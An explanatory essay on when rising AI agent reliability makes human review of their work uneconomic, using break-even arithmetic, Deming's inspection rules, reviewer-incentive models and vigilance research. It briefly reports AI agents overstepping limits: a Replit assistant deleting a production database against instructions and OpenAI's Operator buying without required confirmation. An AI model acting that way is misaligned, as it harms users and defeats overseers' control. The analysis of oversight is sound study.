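# When more reliable AI agents make human review uneconomic

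## What is human review of an AI agent, and what would make it redundant?

Human review of an AI agent is a person's check on something the agent does or produces, made while the person can still stop or correct it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A coding agent, for instance, opens files, edits them, runs commands and submits a finished change. Firms pay people to review agents' work because agents make mistakes. As agents make fewer mistakes, each check prevents less loss, and a firm that counts only that loss will at some point stop paying for the check.

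Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that coding assistants have been widely adopted despite their imperfect reliability because a person approves the output before it takes effect. A customer-service chatbot's mistakes reach the customer without review. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

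### One pull request, from first step to release

Suppose a manager at a firm that sells subscriptions online requests that customers who cancel mid-month get back the unused part of their fee. An AI agent searches the code for the refund routine, changes three files, writes a new test, runs all the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that needs approval before anyone merges it into the shared code. After the merge, the firm releases the new version, and the refund rule applies to real customers. If the rule turns out to be wrong, an engineer can revert (undo) the merge, but this does not recover money already paid out.

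The earliest point at which a person can review an agent's work is while the agent is still doing it. Under per-action approval, the agent stops before each command, or each command that could do damage, and waits for a person to approve it. This is slow, since someone has to stay with a task that may run for hours, but some harm happens long before there is a finished change to review. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, which reviewing a pull request afterwards could not have prevented. They also cite Operator, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the required user confirmation, which shows that an approval step protects users only to the extent that it is enforced.

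In the more familiar form of review, a person approves the finished change. The reviewer reads the lines the agent added and removed, looks at the test results, and approves the work or sends it back. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with a case in which the tests pass and the reviewer has a compact change on the screen, but the record may not show whether the tests exercised the behavior that matters or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. In the refund example, suppose the agent assumed that every month has thirty days and wrote its test for April. The test passes, and the mistake is a single number in an otherwise tidy change.

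A firm can also use sampled review, in which people check only a randomly chosen fraction of the tasks. The reviewer can still block a bad change if the sample is drawn before the merge. After release, the reviewer can only ask for a revert, and the check mainly shows how often the agent goes wrong. In either case, the pull requests outside the sample go through without human review.

Whatever their timing, reviews also differ in whether they can stop a change. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where a reviewer can record a rejection and the change can still go ahead, from an effective gate, where the rejection blocks it. Only the gate is human review in the full sense. Software can make the same check, usually with another AI model as the reviewer, and this is already common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company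 where automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review did.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the subscription firm's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day. Each human review costs $20, a reviewer catches 60% of errors, and each error that gets through costs the firm $2,000. All of these figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

The base error rate is the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. The detection rate is the share of those wrong outputs that a reviewer notices, here 60%. An escaped error is a wrong output that passes every check and takes effect, like the thirty-day month once it starts to shape refunds. With N tasks, a base error rate p and a detection rate d, and a person reviewing every task,

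escaped errors = N × p × (1 − d).

At a base error rate of 5%, the firm's agents produce 500 wrong outputs a day. Reviewers catch 300 of them, and the 200 they miss cost the firm $400,000. Without reviewers, all 500 would escape and cost $1 million.

However, the firm cannot work out the base error rate from its own records, because they only include the errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 300 errors a day, the agent could be making 500 errors with the reviewer noticing 60% of them, or 1,000 errors with the reviewer noticing 30%.

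The base error rate also depends on the work the firm gives the agent. The same agent will have different error rates on changes to button labels and changes to refunds, and a single average for all 10,000 tasks can hide a large difference between them.

### What "redundant" can mean

People who call a human reviewer redundant may mean that the reviewer finds no problems and approves every pull request, month after month. Either a perfect agent or an inattentive reviewer would produce that record, so the firm cannot tell from the approvals alone which it has.

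Or they may mean that review costs more than the losses it prevents. Suppose the base error rate at the subscription firm falls from 5% to 1%. The agents now produce 100 wrong outputs a day, and the reviewers catch 60 of them, which saves $120,000. The reviews still cost $200,000, so the firm loses $80,000 a day by employing the reviewers, even though they are attentive and catch real errors. The break-even error rate, below which a check costs more than the loss it prevents, is somewhere between 1% and 5%.

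Engineers also call a part redundant if another part would do its job if it were missing. A human reviewer is redundant in this sense if something else, such as the tests or an automated reviewer, would find the same errors. Suppose a person and an automated reviewer each catch 60% of errors. If they catch exactly the same errors, the person adds nothing. If their catches are independent, the automated reviewer finds 60% of the errors the person misses, and together they catch 84%. The firm can't tell which case it is in just by knowing that the software's detection rate is as good as the person's.

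The economic argument for dropping human review holds when review costs more than its findings are worth, even if the agent still makes mistakes and no automated reviewer can replace the person. This condition is much easier to meet than the word "redundant" suggests, and a firm can apply the argument correctly while knowing that errors will get through.

### How reliable agents are in late 2026

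The best-known measure of agents' progress is based on task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a set of software tasks would each take a human expert, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

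In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, repeats the caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives the same model's horizon at 80% success as only 4 hours on METR's chart. The horizon is shorter because the 80% measure tolerates fewer failures. Even so, one failure in five is far above the rates at which the subscription firm would consider ending human review.

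By a rough calculation, the task length shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. Suppose a logistic curve, the S-shaped kind that METR fits, is plotted against the logarithm of task length and passes through those two points. The odds of success then double each time the task length halves, from 1 to 1 at 16 hours to 2 to 1 at 8 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours. They reach 99 to 1, a failure rate of 1%, at about ten minutes. The exact number isn't reliable, since it would drop below four minutes if the 80% horizon were 3 hours instead of 4. METR publishes no 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR does expect horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace to those at 50% and 80%.

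METR has since extended its tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The figures in circulation are second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that is a 50% horizon, like METR's headline numbers, it is little guide to how often the agent fails on tasks that take a person an afternoon.

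The update also covers work with no answer key. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The same summary describes recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. Agents do worse on such work, and without an answer key, firms find it harder to measure the agents' base error rate.

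Figures from inside AI companies are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. For the second estimate, he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

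Naam concludes that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. Part of the gap between the chart and real work arises because METR's human times come from people new to the task, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. METR also says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. A pull request in the subscription firm's tangled billing code is probably more like OpenAI's internal tasks than METR's.

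Even so, 46% unaided success does not mean a base error rate of 54%, because an agent can give up or need a hint halfway through without submitting anything wrong. The error rate that matters for review is how often a finished output that looks right is wrong, and neither METR's horizons nor OpenAI's success rates measure that directly.

### Failing less often, and failing predictably

Two agents can have the same base error rate and pose very different problems for a reviewer. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80% of task types and always fails on the other 20%, while another succeeds 80% of the time on every type. The firm can learn which types the first agent fails on and give those to a person. The second agent may fail at a refund change today even if it succeeded at one yesterday.

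Rabanser and colleagues measured this property, which they call outcome consistency. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks: GAIA, which tests general assistance such as web research, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. If an agent succeeds on a share p̂ of its runs at a task, its score for that task is (2p̂ − 1)², and its outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds on four. The agent that always fails on the same fifth of its tasks would therefore score 1 overall, while the one that fails on every task one time in five would score 0.36, even though both are equally accurate.

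Outcome consistency was low across all the models. A broader reliability score, which also covers robustness and the quality of the agents' own confidence estimates, improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. This is compatible with METR's steep curve, because errors on a task of given length can become rarer while the remaining ones stay just as hard to foresee. The evidence is limited to two benchmarks, one of them cut down to 26 tasks, and it predates GPT-6 Astra.

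A figure for a newer model supports the same conclusion. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, in a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It missed the other 37.5% at least once. Its average error rate would be 7.5% if it missed each of those only once, and 37.5% if it missed them every time. The all-five score cannot narrow that range, just as an average alone cannot show how consistent an agent is.

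METR found a similar mixture in an older model. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and succeeded in only some attempts at the rest.

A firm might hope to have people review only the work the agent marks as doubtful. This requires the agent's stated confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. An agent that reports 90% confidence on everything and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the firm choose what to review. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones had generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it had not, and in some of the newest models it was worse.

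They also counted rule violations in the customer-service tests, using an AI model as the judge. The most recent models broke the rules far less often, and severe violations were rare. The most common remaining violation was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of mistake the thirty-day month would cause at the subscription firm.

If the firm's base error rate fell to one in a thousand, its agents would still produce ten wrong outputs a day. These might be ten unrelated mistakes costing $2,000 each, ten copies of one fault in the refund code, or errors that neither the tests nor the reviewers were prepared for. The average is the same in every case, and the firm would use that average to decide to stop checking, even though it doesn't show which errors would remain or who would see them.

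## At what error rate does checking stop paying?

A review pays for itself if the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs. With a base error rate p and a detection rate d, the chance of a catch on any one task is p × d, and each catch saves the firm the loss from one escaped error, L. Review is therefore worth doing as long as

p × d × L > cost of review.

The break-even error rate is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

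break-even p = cost of review / (d × L).

For the subscription firm, whose figures are invented, the break-even error rate is 20 / (0.6 × 2,000), or 1.67%. At that rate the agents produce about 167 wrong outputs a day and the reviewers catch 100 of them. Catching those errors saves the firm $200,000 a day, the same amount the reviews cost.

| Base error rate | Loss prevented per task | Net value of a $20 review | Net value per day |
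|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60 | +$40 | +$400,000 |
| 1.67% | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | $12 | −$8 | −$80,000 |
| 0.1% | $1.20 | −$18.80 | −$188,000 |

In the last row, the reviewers read 10,000 pull requests a day and catch six errors, at a cost of more than $33,000 each.

When the base error rate falls just below the break-even rate of 1.67%, the firm stops reviewing and saves the $200,000, and the number of errors that escape each day jumps from 67 to 167. The firm is no worse off, but its customers encounter two and a half times as many errors. The number of escaped errors doesn't return to 67 a day until the base error rate falls to 0.67%.

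### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers face the same choice when they buy parts. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the statistician W. Edwards Deming compares k₁, the cost of inspecting one part, with k₂, the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a finished product that fails because of a bad part. Inspecting nothing is cheapest if even the worst batch will have a defect rate below k₁/k₂, and inspecting everything is cheapest if even the best batch will have a rate above it.

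A manufacturer should inspect every part if the average inspection saves more than it costs, and none if it saves less. Inspecting a random half can't be cheaper than both options, because each inspection has the same expected saving and cost. The same holds for reviewing agents' tasks, as long as the firm can't tell the risky ones from the safe ones and doesn't need the reviews for information.

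One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Only one or two in 10,000 were defective. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the production line cost a hundred times as much as the test, so the break-even rate was 1%, far above the actual rate. The manufacturer was wasting almost 30 cents per circuit. Each set had 60 circuits, so the waste came to nearly 10% of the cost of making the set.

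However, Deming assumes that the manufacturer tests every finished product before shipping it, and that a bad part always makes the product fail. A manufacturer that skips the early inspection therefore pays more to fix defects later, but none reach the customer. The subscription firm has no guarantee of a later test, so if it merges a change without review, a customer may find the error.

Deming's rule also assumes that inspection catches every error. With a perfect reviewer, the subscription firm's break-even rate would be 1% instead of 1.67%. In another of Deming's examples, a bank pays 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct an error later, and about one transaction in 1,000 is wrong. The break-even rate is one in 2,000, so under the rule the bank should check every transaction. But Deming adds that a person checking such work may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds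 at best. If the checker finds half, the break-even rate doubles to one in 1,000, which is about the bank's actual error rate, so checking would roughly break even. For critical work, Deming would rather have two people do the calculation separately and a machine compare their results.

Deming warns against adopting "no inspection" as a policy when a firm doesn't know its defect rate. The buyer needs records that show whether the parts' defect rate will be above or below the break-even rate. To apply the rule to an average rate, the buyer also needs a stable process, one whose defect rate varies only at random around a steady mean. Even then, Deming advises the buyer to keep looking at some incoming batches to stay informed.

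If quality instead swings widely and unpredictably across the break-even rate, Deming suggests either inspecting everything or following Joyce Orsini's rules. Under these rules, when k₂ is between 10 and 1,000 times k₁, the buyer tests 200 parts from each batch, accepts the rest if all 200 are sound, and inspects the rest if any are defective. An escaped error costs the subscription firm 100 times as much as a review, so it would follow this rule whenever it couldn't trust its average error rate.

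An AI agent is a stable process only while its model, tools and mix of tasks stay much the same. Switching to a new model is like changing suppliers, so the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one.

In a 1985 article in the *Journal of Quality Technology*, Papadakis analyzed several examples of manufacturers that had followed Deming's rule and saved money by inspecting everything where the rule favored it. Deming's goal was to improve the process until inspection became unnecessary. In several of the examples, the process had not reached that point after a long time, and Papadakis concluded that full inspection would remain necessary indefinitely.

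### When the reviewer chooses how long to look

The break-even formula and Deming's rule both treat checking as all-or-nothing. But a reviewer can also spend two minutes on a pull request instead of twenty. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how long to look at an AI's draft, and measures all costs in minutes.

If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

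s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. This is called exponential detection, and it comes from the theory of searching for targets at sea and elsewhere, developed in the 1940s. Looking for κ minutes finds 63% of errors. Another κ minutes finds 63% of those that remain, so each extra minute is worth less than the one before.

An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs c minutes later on. Finding an error therefore saves c − R minutes. At the start of the review, each minute of looking saves p(c − R)/κ minutes on average, where p is again the base error rate. If this is less than one, looking costs more than it saves from the first moment, and the reviewer should not look at all. The threshold is therefore

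p = κ / (c − R).

Lijo's worked example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, so an escaped error takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%.

When the base error rate p is above the threshold, the reviewer should keep looking until another minute of review saves only a minute. Review reduces the share of drafts that still contain an error from p to p × e^(−V/κ), and the reviewer should stop when this share reaches the threshold, κ/(c − R). The reviewer therefore leaves the same share of drafts wrong, whatever the base error rate was. The table applies the formulas to Lijo's example.

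| Base error rate | Best time to look | Share of errors caught | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | none | 0% | 0.1% |

When the agent's base error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer spends 11.5 fewer minutes on each draft, but just as many errors escape. Escaped errors fall with the base error rate only after checking stops. In this model, stopping at the right point does not raise the average number of escaped errors, because the reviewer was already checking so briefly that almost all errors escaped.

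The subscription firm's errors jumped from 67 to 167 because it could only buy a $20 review or none. Suppose instead that the $20 review is one point on an exponential curve, that the firm can buy any amount of review time at the same price per minute, and that repairs are free. The threshold then falls from 1.67% to about 1.09%, because reviewers catch the most errors in the first minutes. At a base error rate of 1.67%, where a $20 review only breaks even, a $9 review would catch about a third of the errors and gain the firm about $2 per task. At 5%, the firm should spend about $33 per task and catch 78%. In both cases, about 109 errors would escape each day.

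Lijo also tests two other detection curves, one where errors get harder to find as the search goes on and one where they get easier. Under both, the best checking time no longer follows the simple formula, and the escape rate drifts as the agent improves. If the reviewer stops at the first error found instead of reading for a fixed time, slightly more errors escape as the agent improves, until checking stops altogether. The share of drafts that go out wrong is 0.60% at a base error rate of 30%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%.

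A more serious problem is that a reviewer needs time to understand a change before finding anything wrong with it. Suppose this takes ten minutes in Lijo's example. Any useful review then takes more than ten minutes, so the reviewer can't gradually reduce it to a few seconds. By the same arithmetic, checking is now worthwhile only above a base error rate of about 3.8%. When the rate falls below that, checking stops and the share of drafts that go out wrong jumps from 0.85% to 3.8%. Code review probably works more like this, so the claim that stopping doesn't worsen the average depends on whether a very short look is useful.

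### When the reviewer believes the wrong error rate

So far the reviewer has known the agent's true error rate. Lijo also considers over-trust, where the reviewer believes the agent makes fewer errors than it does. Whatever the shape of the detection curve, a reviewer who believes the error rate is lower spends no more time checking and catches no more errors, a result Lijo calls "faster and worse".

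With exponential detection, a reviewer who believes the error rate is m times lower than it really is, but still checks a little, lets m times as many errors through. After subtracting the time saved on checking, the net loss per draft is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes. In Lijo's example, underestimating the error rate by a factor of ten saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but leads to a net loss of 33.5 minutes, while overestimating it by the same factor leads to a net loss of only about 7 minutes. A firm that is unsure of its agents' error rate therefore does better to guess too high.

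The first figure applies only if the true error rate is above 8.5%, since otherwise the over-trusting reviewer doesn't check at all. If the true rate is 5% but the reviewer believes it is 0.5%, every error gets through, so 5% of drafts go out wrong, about six times as many as when the reviewer knows the true rate.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some of the briefs contained one wrong figure, planted by Lijo. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours lost. Checking everything was therefore better than checking nothing if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

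In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. At 2%, the reviewer made no lookups in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, close to the break-even rate, it checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% and above it did so in all of them. The average number of lookups rose with the error rate, as the model predicts, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine.

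The reviewer switched abruptly even though a partial check was useful. When Lijo limited the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Lijo estimates that a single lookup would have beaten both extremes by about four minutes per draft at a 5% error rate, and by less than a minute at 2%. The reviewer lost little by switching this way, but it did not behave like the reviewer in the model.

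Lijo then gave the reviewer a false error rate of 3% for a set of 40 drafts in which 30% were wrong. The reviewer made no lookups on 29 of them, whereas it had checked every one when it knew the true rate. On average, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. By the time values in the reviewer's instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking and caused 135 minutes of loss per draft.

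A warning barely helped. In another 40 reviews, Lijo again gave the 3% figure but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of these reviews, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Of the 40 briefs, 17.5% went out with errors. Across all these tests, the reviewer corrected every error whose line it looked up.

The experiment tested one AI model, using planted errors and costs stated in the model's instructions. It does not show how people behave. It also could not test the most surprising prediction, a steady rate of escaped errors, because nine lookups caught every error wherever the reviewer checked fully.

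Lijo also ran a comparison with no planted errors. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, wrote the drafts, and the reviewer was told nothing about the model's record. The reviewer checked every line of all 20 drafts and found nothing to correct, which is when the economic argument against review is strongest. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Claude Sonnet 5.5 write the briefs alone, with no gain in accuracy.

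### What the calculation assumes

The subscription firm's break-even error rate is 1.67% only if reviewers keep catching 60% of errors. If they caught only 30% as errors became rarer, the break-even rate would double to 3.33%. The firm would then have a reason to end review because its reviewers had become less attentive, not because the agents were more reliable.

The firm must also know its base error rate, which it can only learn by having people check many outputs. Suppose it believes the rate is 1% when it is really 3%. By ending review, it loses $16 per task, or $160,000 a day. Continuing review unnecessarily wastes at most $20 per task, even if the agents make no errors, but the loss from wrongly stopping has no such limit and can be especially large when an escaped error is expensive.

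The firm multiplies the number of errors by a standard loss, as if each error were a separate event. If one fault in the refund code produces a hundred wrong refunds, a reviewer who notices one can stop the rest. That review is worth far more than the $1,200 in expected savings from reviewing a wrong output.

The $2,000 is an average, and a firm is likely to estimate it from errors it has already seen. Suppose one escaped error in a thousand costs $2 million and the others cost $2,000. The true average is then about $4,000, and the break-even rate is 0.83% instead of 1.67%. With no review and a base error rate of 0.1%, ten errors escape each day, so a $2 million error would escape about once every hundred days, and the firm might well end review before it had seen one.

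Some losses never appear in a firm's accounts. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, states that "no one can calculate the cost of a defective item" once it is on the market. His later book explains that repairs and replacements are only a small part of that cost, because the manufacturer also loses the future business of the unhappy customer and of people who hear the story. A firm with no good estimate of its losses can instead calculate what Lijo calls the break-even defect cost, the cost per escaped error at which a faster way of working stops being worthwhile. At a base error rate of 1%, ending review saves the subscription firm $20 per task and lets through six extra errors per thousand tasks, so it pays only if an escaped error costs less than about $3,300. At 0.1%, the limit is about $33,000. A manager may find it easier to judge whether a wrong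 refund rule could cost more than $33,000 than to name an exact figure.

The calculation also assumes that whoever decides on review bears the whole loss. If customers bear half of each $2,000 loss and the firm counts only its own half, its break-even rate doubles to 3.33%. A similar mismatch can arise inside a firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. The worker weighs their own effort against their own share of the benefits and losses. In one illustration, the institution's loss from a failure is twice the worker's. Even a perfectly rational worker may then check less than the institution would want. Small differences in ability can also shift a worker abruptly between doing the task alone, delegating it with checks and delegating it without any.

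### What moves the break-even rate

The break-even error rate is lower for tasks where errors cost more. Suppose one in twenty of the subscription firm's tasks affects refunds, where an escaped error costs $20,000, and an escaped error in any other task costs about $1,050. The average is still about $2,000. At a base error rate of 1%, reviewing everything loses the firm $80,000 a day, but reviewing only the 500 refund tasks gains it $50,000 a day. The all-or-none rule applies within each kind of task, so a firm that uses one average for all of them may drop its most valuable reviews along with the wasteful ones.

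Whether larger tasks are worth reviewing depends on how quickly the cost of review grows with the size of the task. If the firm combines ten tasks that each have a 1% chance of an error, the combined task has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one. If the loss is still $2,000 and the reviewer still catches 60% of faulty outputs, a review prevents about $115 of loss on average. The review still loses money if the reviewer has to read ten times as much, at a cost of $200, but it gains about $65 if the reviewer can check the result for $50. METR's curves also show that agents fail more often on longer tasks, so a firm that responds to each improvement by handing over longer tasks may see little drop in its base error rate.

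Cheaper checking lowers the break-even rate. At $5 per review, the subscription firm should keep reviewing until the rate falls to 0.42%. Faster checking also helps in Lijo's model, where halving the time a reviewer needs to find an error halves the number that escape while checking continues. Deming gives an example from 1971, in which a calculation had put the best workload at 60 items a day for each inspector. That would have required more inspectors than the company could easily find. Better supervision and changes to the physical conditions of the work tripled the best workload. Deming concludes that such a calculation finds the best choice only under existing conditions, and that a company may do better to change them. For a software firm, this could mean having the agent submit smaller changes with evidence that a reviewer can check quickly.

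An automated reviewer can instead raise the error rate at which human review breaks even. If the subscription firm adds software that catches 60% of errors before a person sees the work, and the person catches 60% of those that remain, human review breaks even at a base error rate of 4.17%, because the software has already removed most of the errors.

The $20 may not fully reflect the time review takes. In OpenAI's GDPval, a set of professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to grade an output. Using grading as a stand-in for review, Lijo calculates that if every output is reviewed, the work could go at most about 3.7 times faster than experts doing it themselves, even if the AI worked instantly. As agents get faster, review takes up a larger share of the total time, and a firm that values speed will count the delay as another drawback of checking.

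The number of tasks doesn't affect the break-even error rate as long as the cost per review stays the same, but it does affect the total harm. Suppose the subscription firm stops reviewing, and its base error rate then falls from 1% to 0.1% while its agents go from 10,000 tasks a day to 200,000. Each task is ten times less likely to go wrong, but escaped errors rise from 100 a day to 200.

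## Do reviewers catch less as agents make fewer mistakes?

In the subscription firm's break-even calculation, reviewers catch 60% of errors however rare the errors become. But they may catch a smaller share as the agents improve. Reviewers have less to gain from reading carefully when there is almost nothing to find, people tend to miss things they seldom see, and reviewers who rarely see a failure may lose the skill to recognize one.

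### Paying people to look for rare errors

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, describe a "human-AI contracting paradox". A firm can't see how much effort a reviewer makes, so it has to base pay on results. As the AI's errors become rarer, the reviewer's effort affects the results less, and the firm must pay more to make that effort worthwhile. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, a firm may then rationally delay using a better AI, rely on AI alone, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It may do so even when a person and the AI together would produce the best outcome.

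Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model the detection rate, q(e), depends on the reviewer's effort e, which has a personal cost c(e). With a base error rate p, the final output is correct with probability

1 − p + p × q(e).

The firm bases pay only on whether final outputs are correct, and pay can't be negative. If the agent makes a mistake with probability p, a reviewer who approves everything unread delivers correct work with probability 1 − p, so effort can raise that probability by at most p.

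Suppose the firm pays a reward R for each correct output. The reviewer works harder until the extra expected reward from a little more effort equals its extra cost:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e),

where the primes mark how fast detection and cost rise with effort. If p falls to a tenth, R must be ten times as large to keep effort where it was. Checking only a random sample of outputs doesn't help, because the reward per checked output must then rise to make up for the outputs nobody checks.

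Suppose that catching 60% of errors costs a reviewer at the subscription firm $20 worth of effort per task, and that this cost rises with the square of the detection rate. Around 60%, each further percentage point of detection costs the reviewer about 67 cents. At a base error rate of 5%, that extra point raises the chance of a correct output by only 0.05 of a percentage point. To make it worth the reviewer's effort, the firm must pay about $1,333 per correct output, for a review that prevents $60 of loss. The firm would pay almost all of that money for outputs the agent got right without the reviewer's help.

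| Base error rate | Loss prevented per task | Expected pay with a fixed reward per correct output | Least expected pay under any one accuracy-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60 | $1,307 | $80 |
| 1% | $12 | $6,640 | $123 |
| 0.1% | $1.20 | $66,640 | $184 |

The last column applies a second theorem to the same example. Yin and colleagues also consider more elaborate rules that base pay on the whole record of right and wrong outputs, such as a bonus for accuracy above a target. If the reviewer cares only about average pay, pay must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. In the example, each tenfold drop in the error rate adds at least $61 per task. As accuracy approaches 100%, effort can add only ever smaller fractions of a percentage point, so each fraction has to earn the reviewer more than the last, and total pay has no upper limit.

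At a 5% error rate, review is well worth the $20 of effort it takes, but getting it done under any rule of this kind costs at least $80.

The proof of the second theorem, however, requires one payment rule to sustain effort at every error rate, whereas a firm can change its rule as its agents improve. With the same invented costs and a 5% error rate, a bonus of about $2,165 for every batch of 25 tasks without an error would sustain the same effort for about $52 per task. At an error rate of 0.1%, the firm could keep the cost near that level by using batches of about 1,250 tasks. Pay therefore need not rise sharply as errors become rarer, but the firm would have to determine whether every output in a batch was right, and a reviewer who worked exactly as hard as intended would earn nothing on about 40% of batches.

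Most employed reviewers receive a salary, so the problem is more likely to reduce their effort than to raise their pay. Knowledge at Wharton describes organizations that "either overpay for supervision or quietly lose it."

A firm may also stop asking for careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who always succeeds with high effort and succeeds with probability s with low effort. The worker chooses high effort only if the reward for success is at least

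(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) / (1 − s).

They assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. Careful work then takes more extra effort, and the firm must offer a larger reward to get it. The firm may instead redesign the job around low effort, even when careful work would create more value in total, so a reviewer who approves everything may be doing the job as designed. If AI also raises the chance that low effort succeeds, careful work adds less to the chance of success, and the reward must rise further for the same reason as in Yin and colleagues' model.

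If agents failed predictably, it would be cheaper for firms to pay reviewers to check carefully. If an agent with a 1% error rate made all its mistakes in a known tenth of its tasks, the error rate there would be 10%, and reviewers could ignore the rest. Bastani and Cachon therefore favor AI that is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents succeed and fail inconsistently on the same task, which suggests that firms don't yet have such agents.

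### Why people miss what they rarely see

Apart from any effect of pay, people find rare things harder to spot. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues showed this with an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold. Researchers have since found the same low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

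*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It used signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well searchers can tell targets from everything else) from criterion (how much evidence they want before reporting a target). When targets were rare, people demanded far more evidence, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not change significantly.

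A stricter criterion also reduces false alarms, which the break-even formula ignores. Suppose a reviewer at the subscription firm catches 60% of wrong changes and needlessly sends back 5% of sound ones. Under the standard version of the theory, an equally sensitive reviewer who catches only 30% of wrong changes would send back about 0.8% of sound ones. At a base error rate of 1%, the stricter criterion would let through 30 more errors a day, costing $60,000, but prevent about 420 needless returns. The firm would save money overall if each needless return cost more than about $143 in engineers' time and delay. A falling detection rate can therefore be a sensible response to rarer errors, although the reviewer and the firm may weigh missed errors and false alarms differently.

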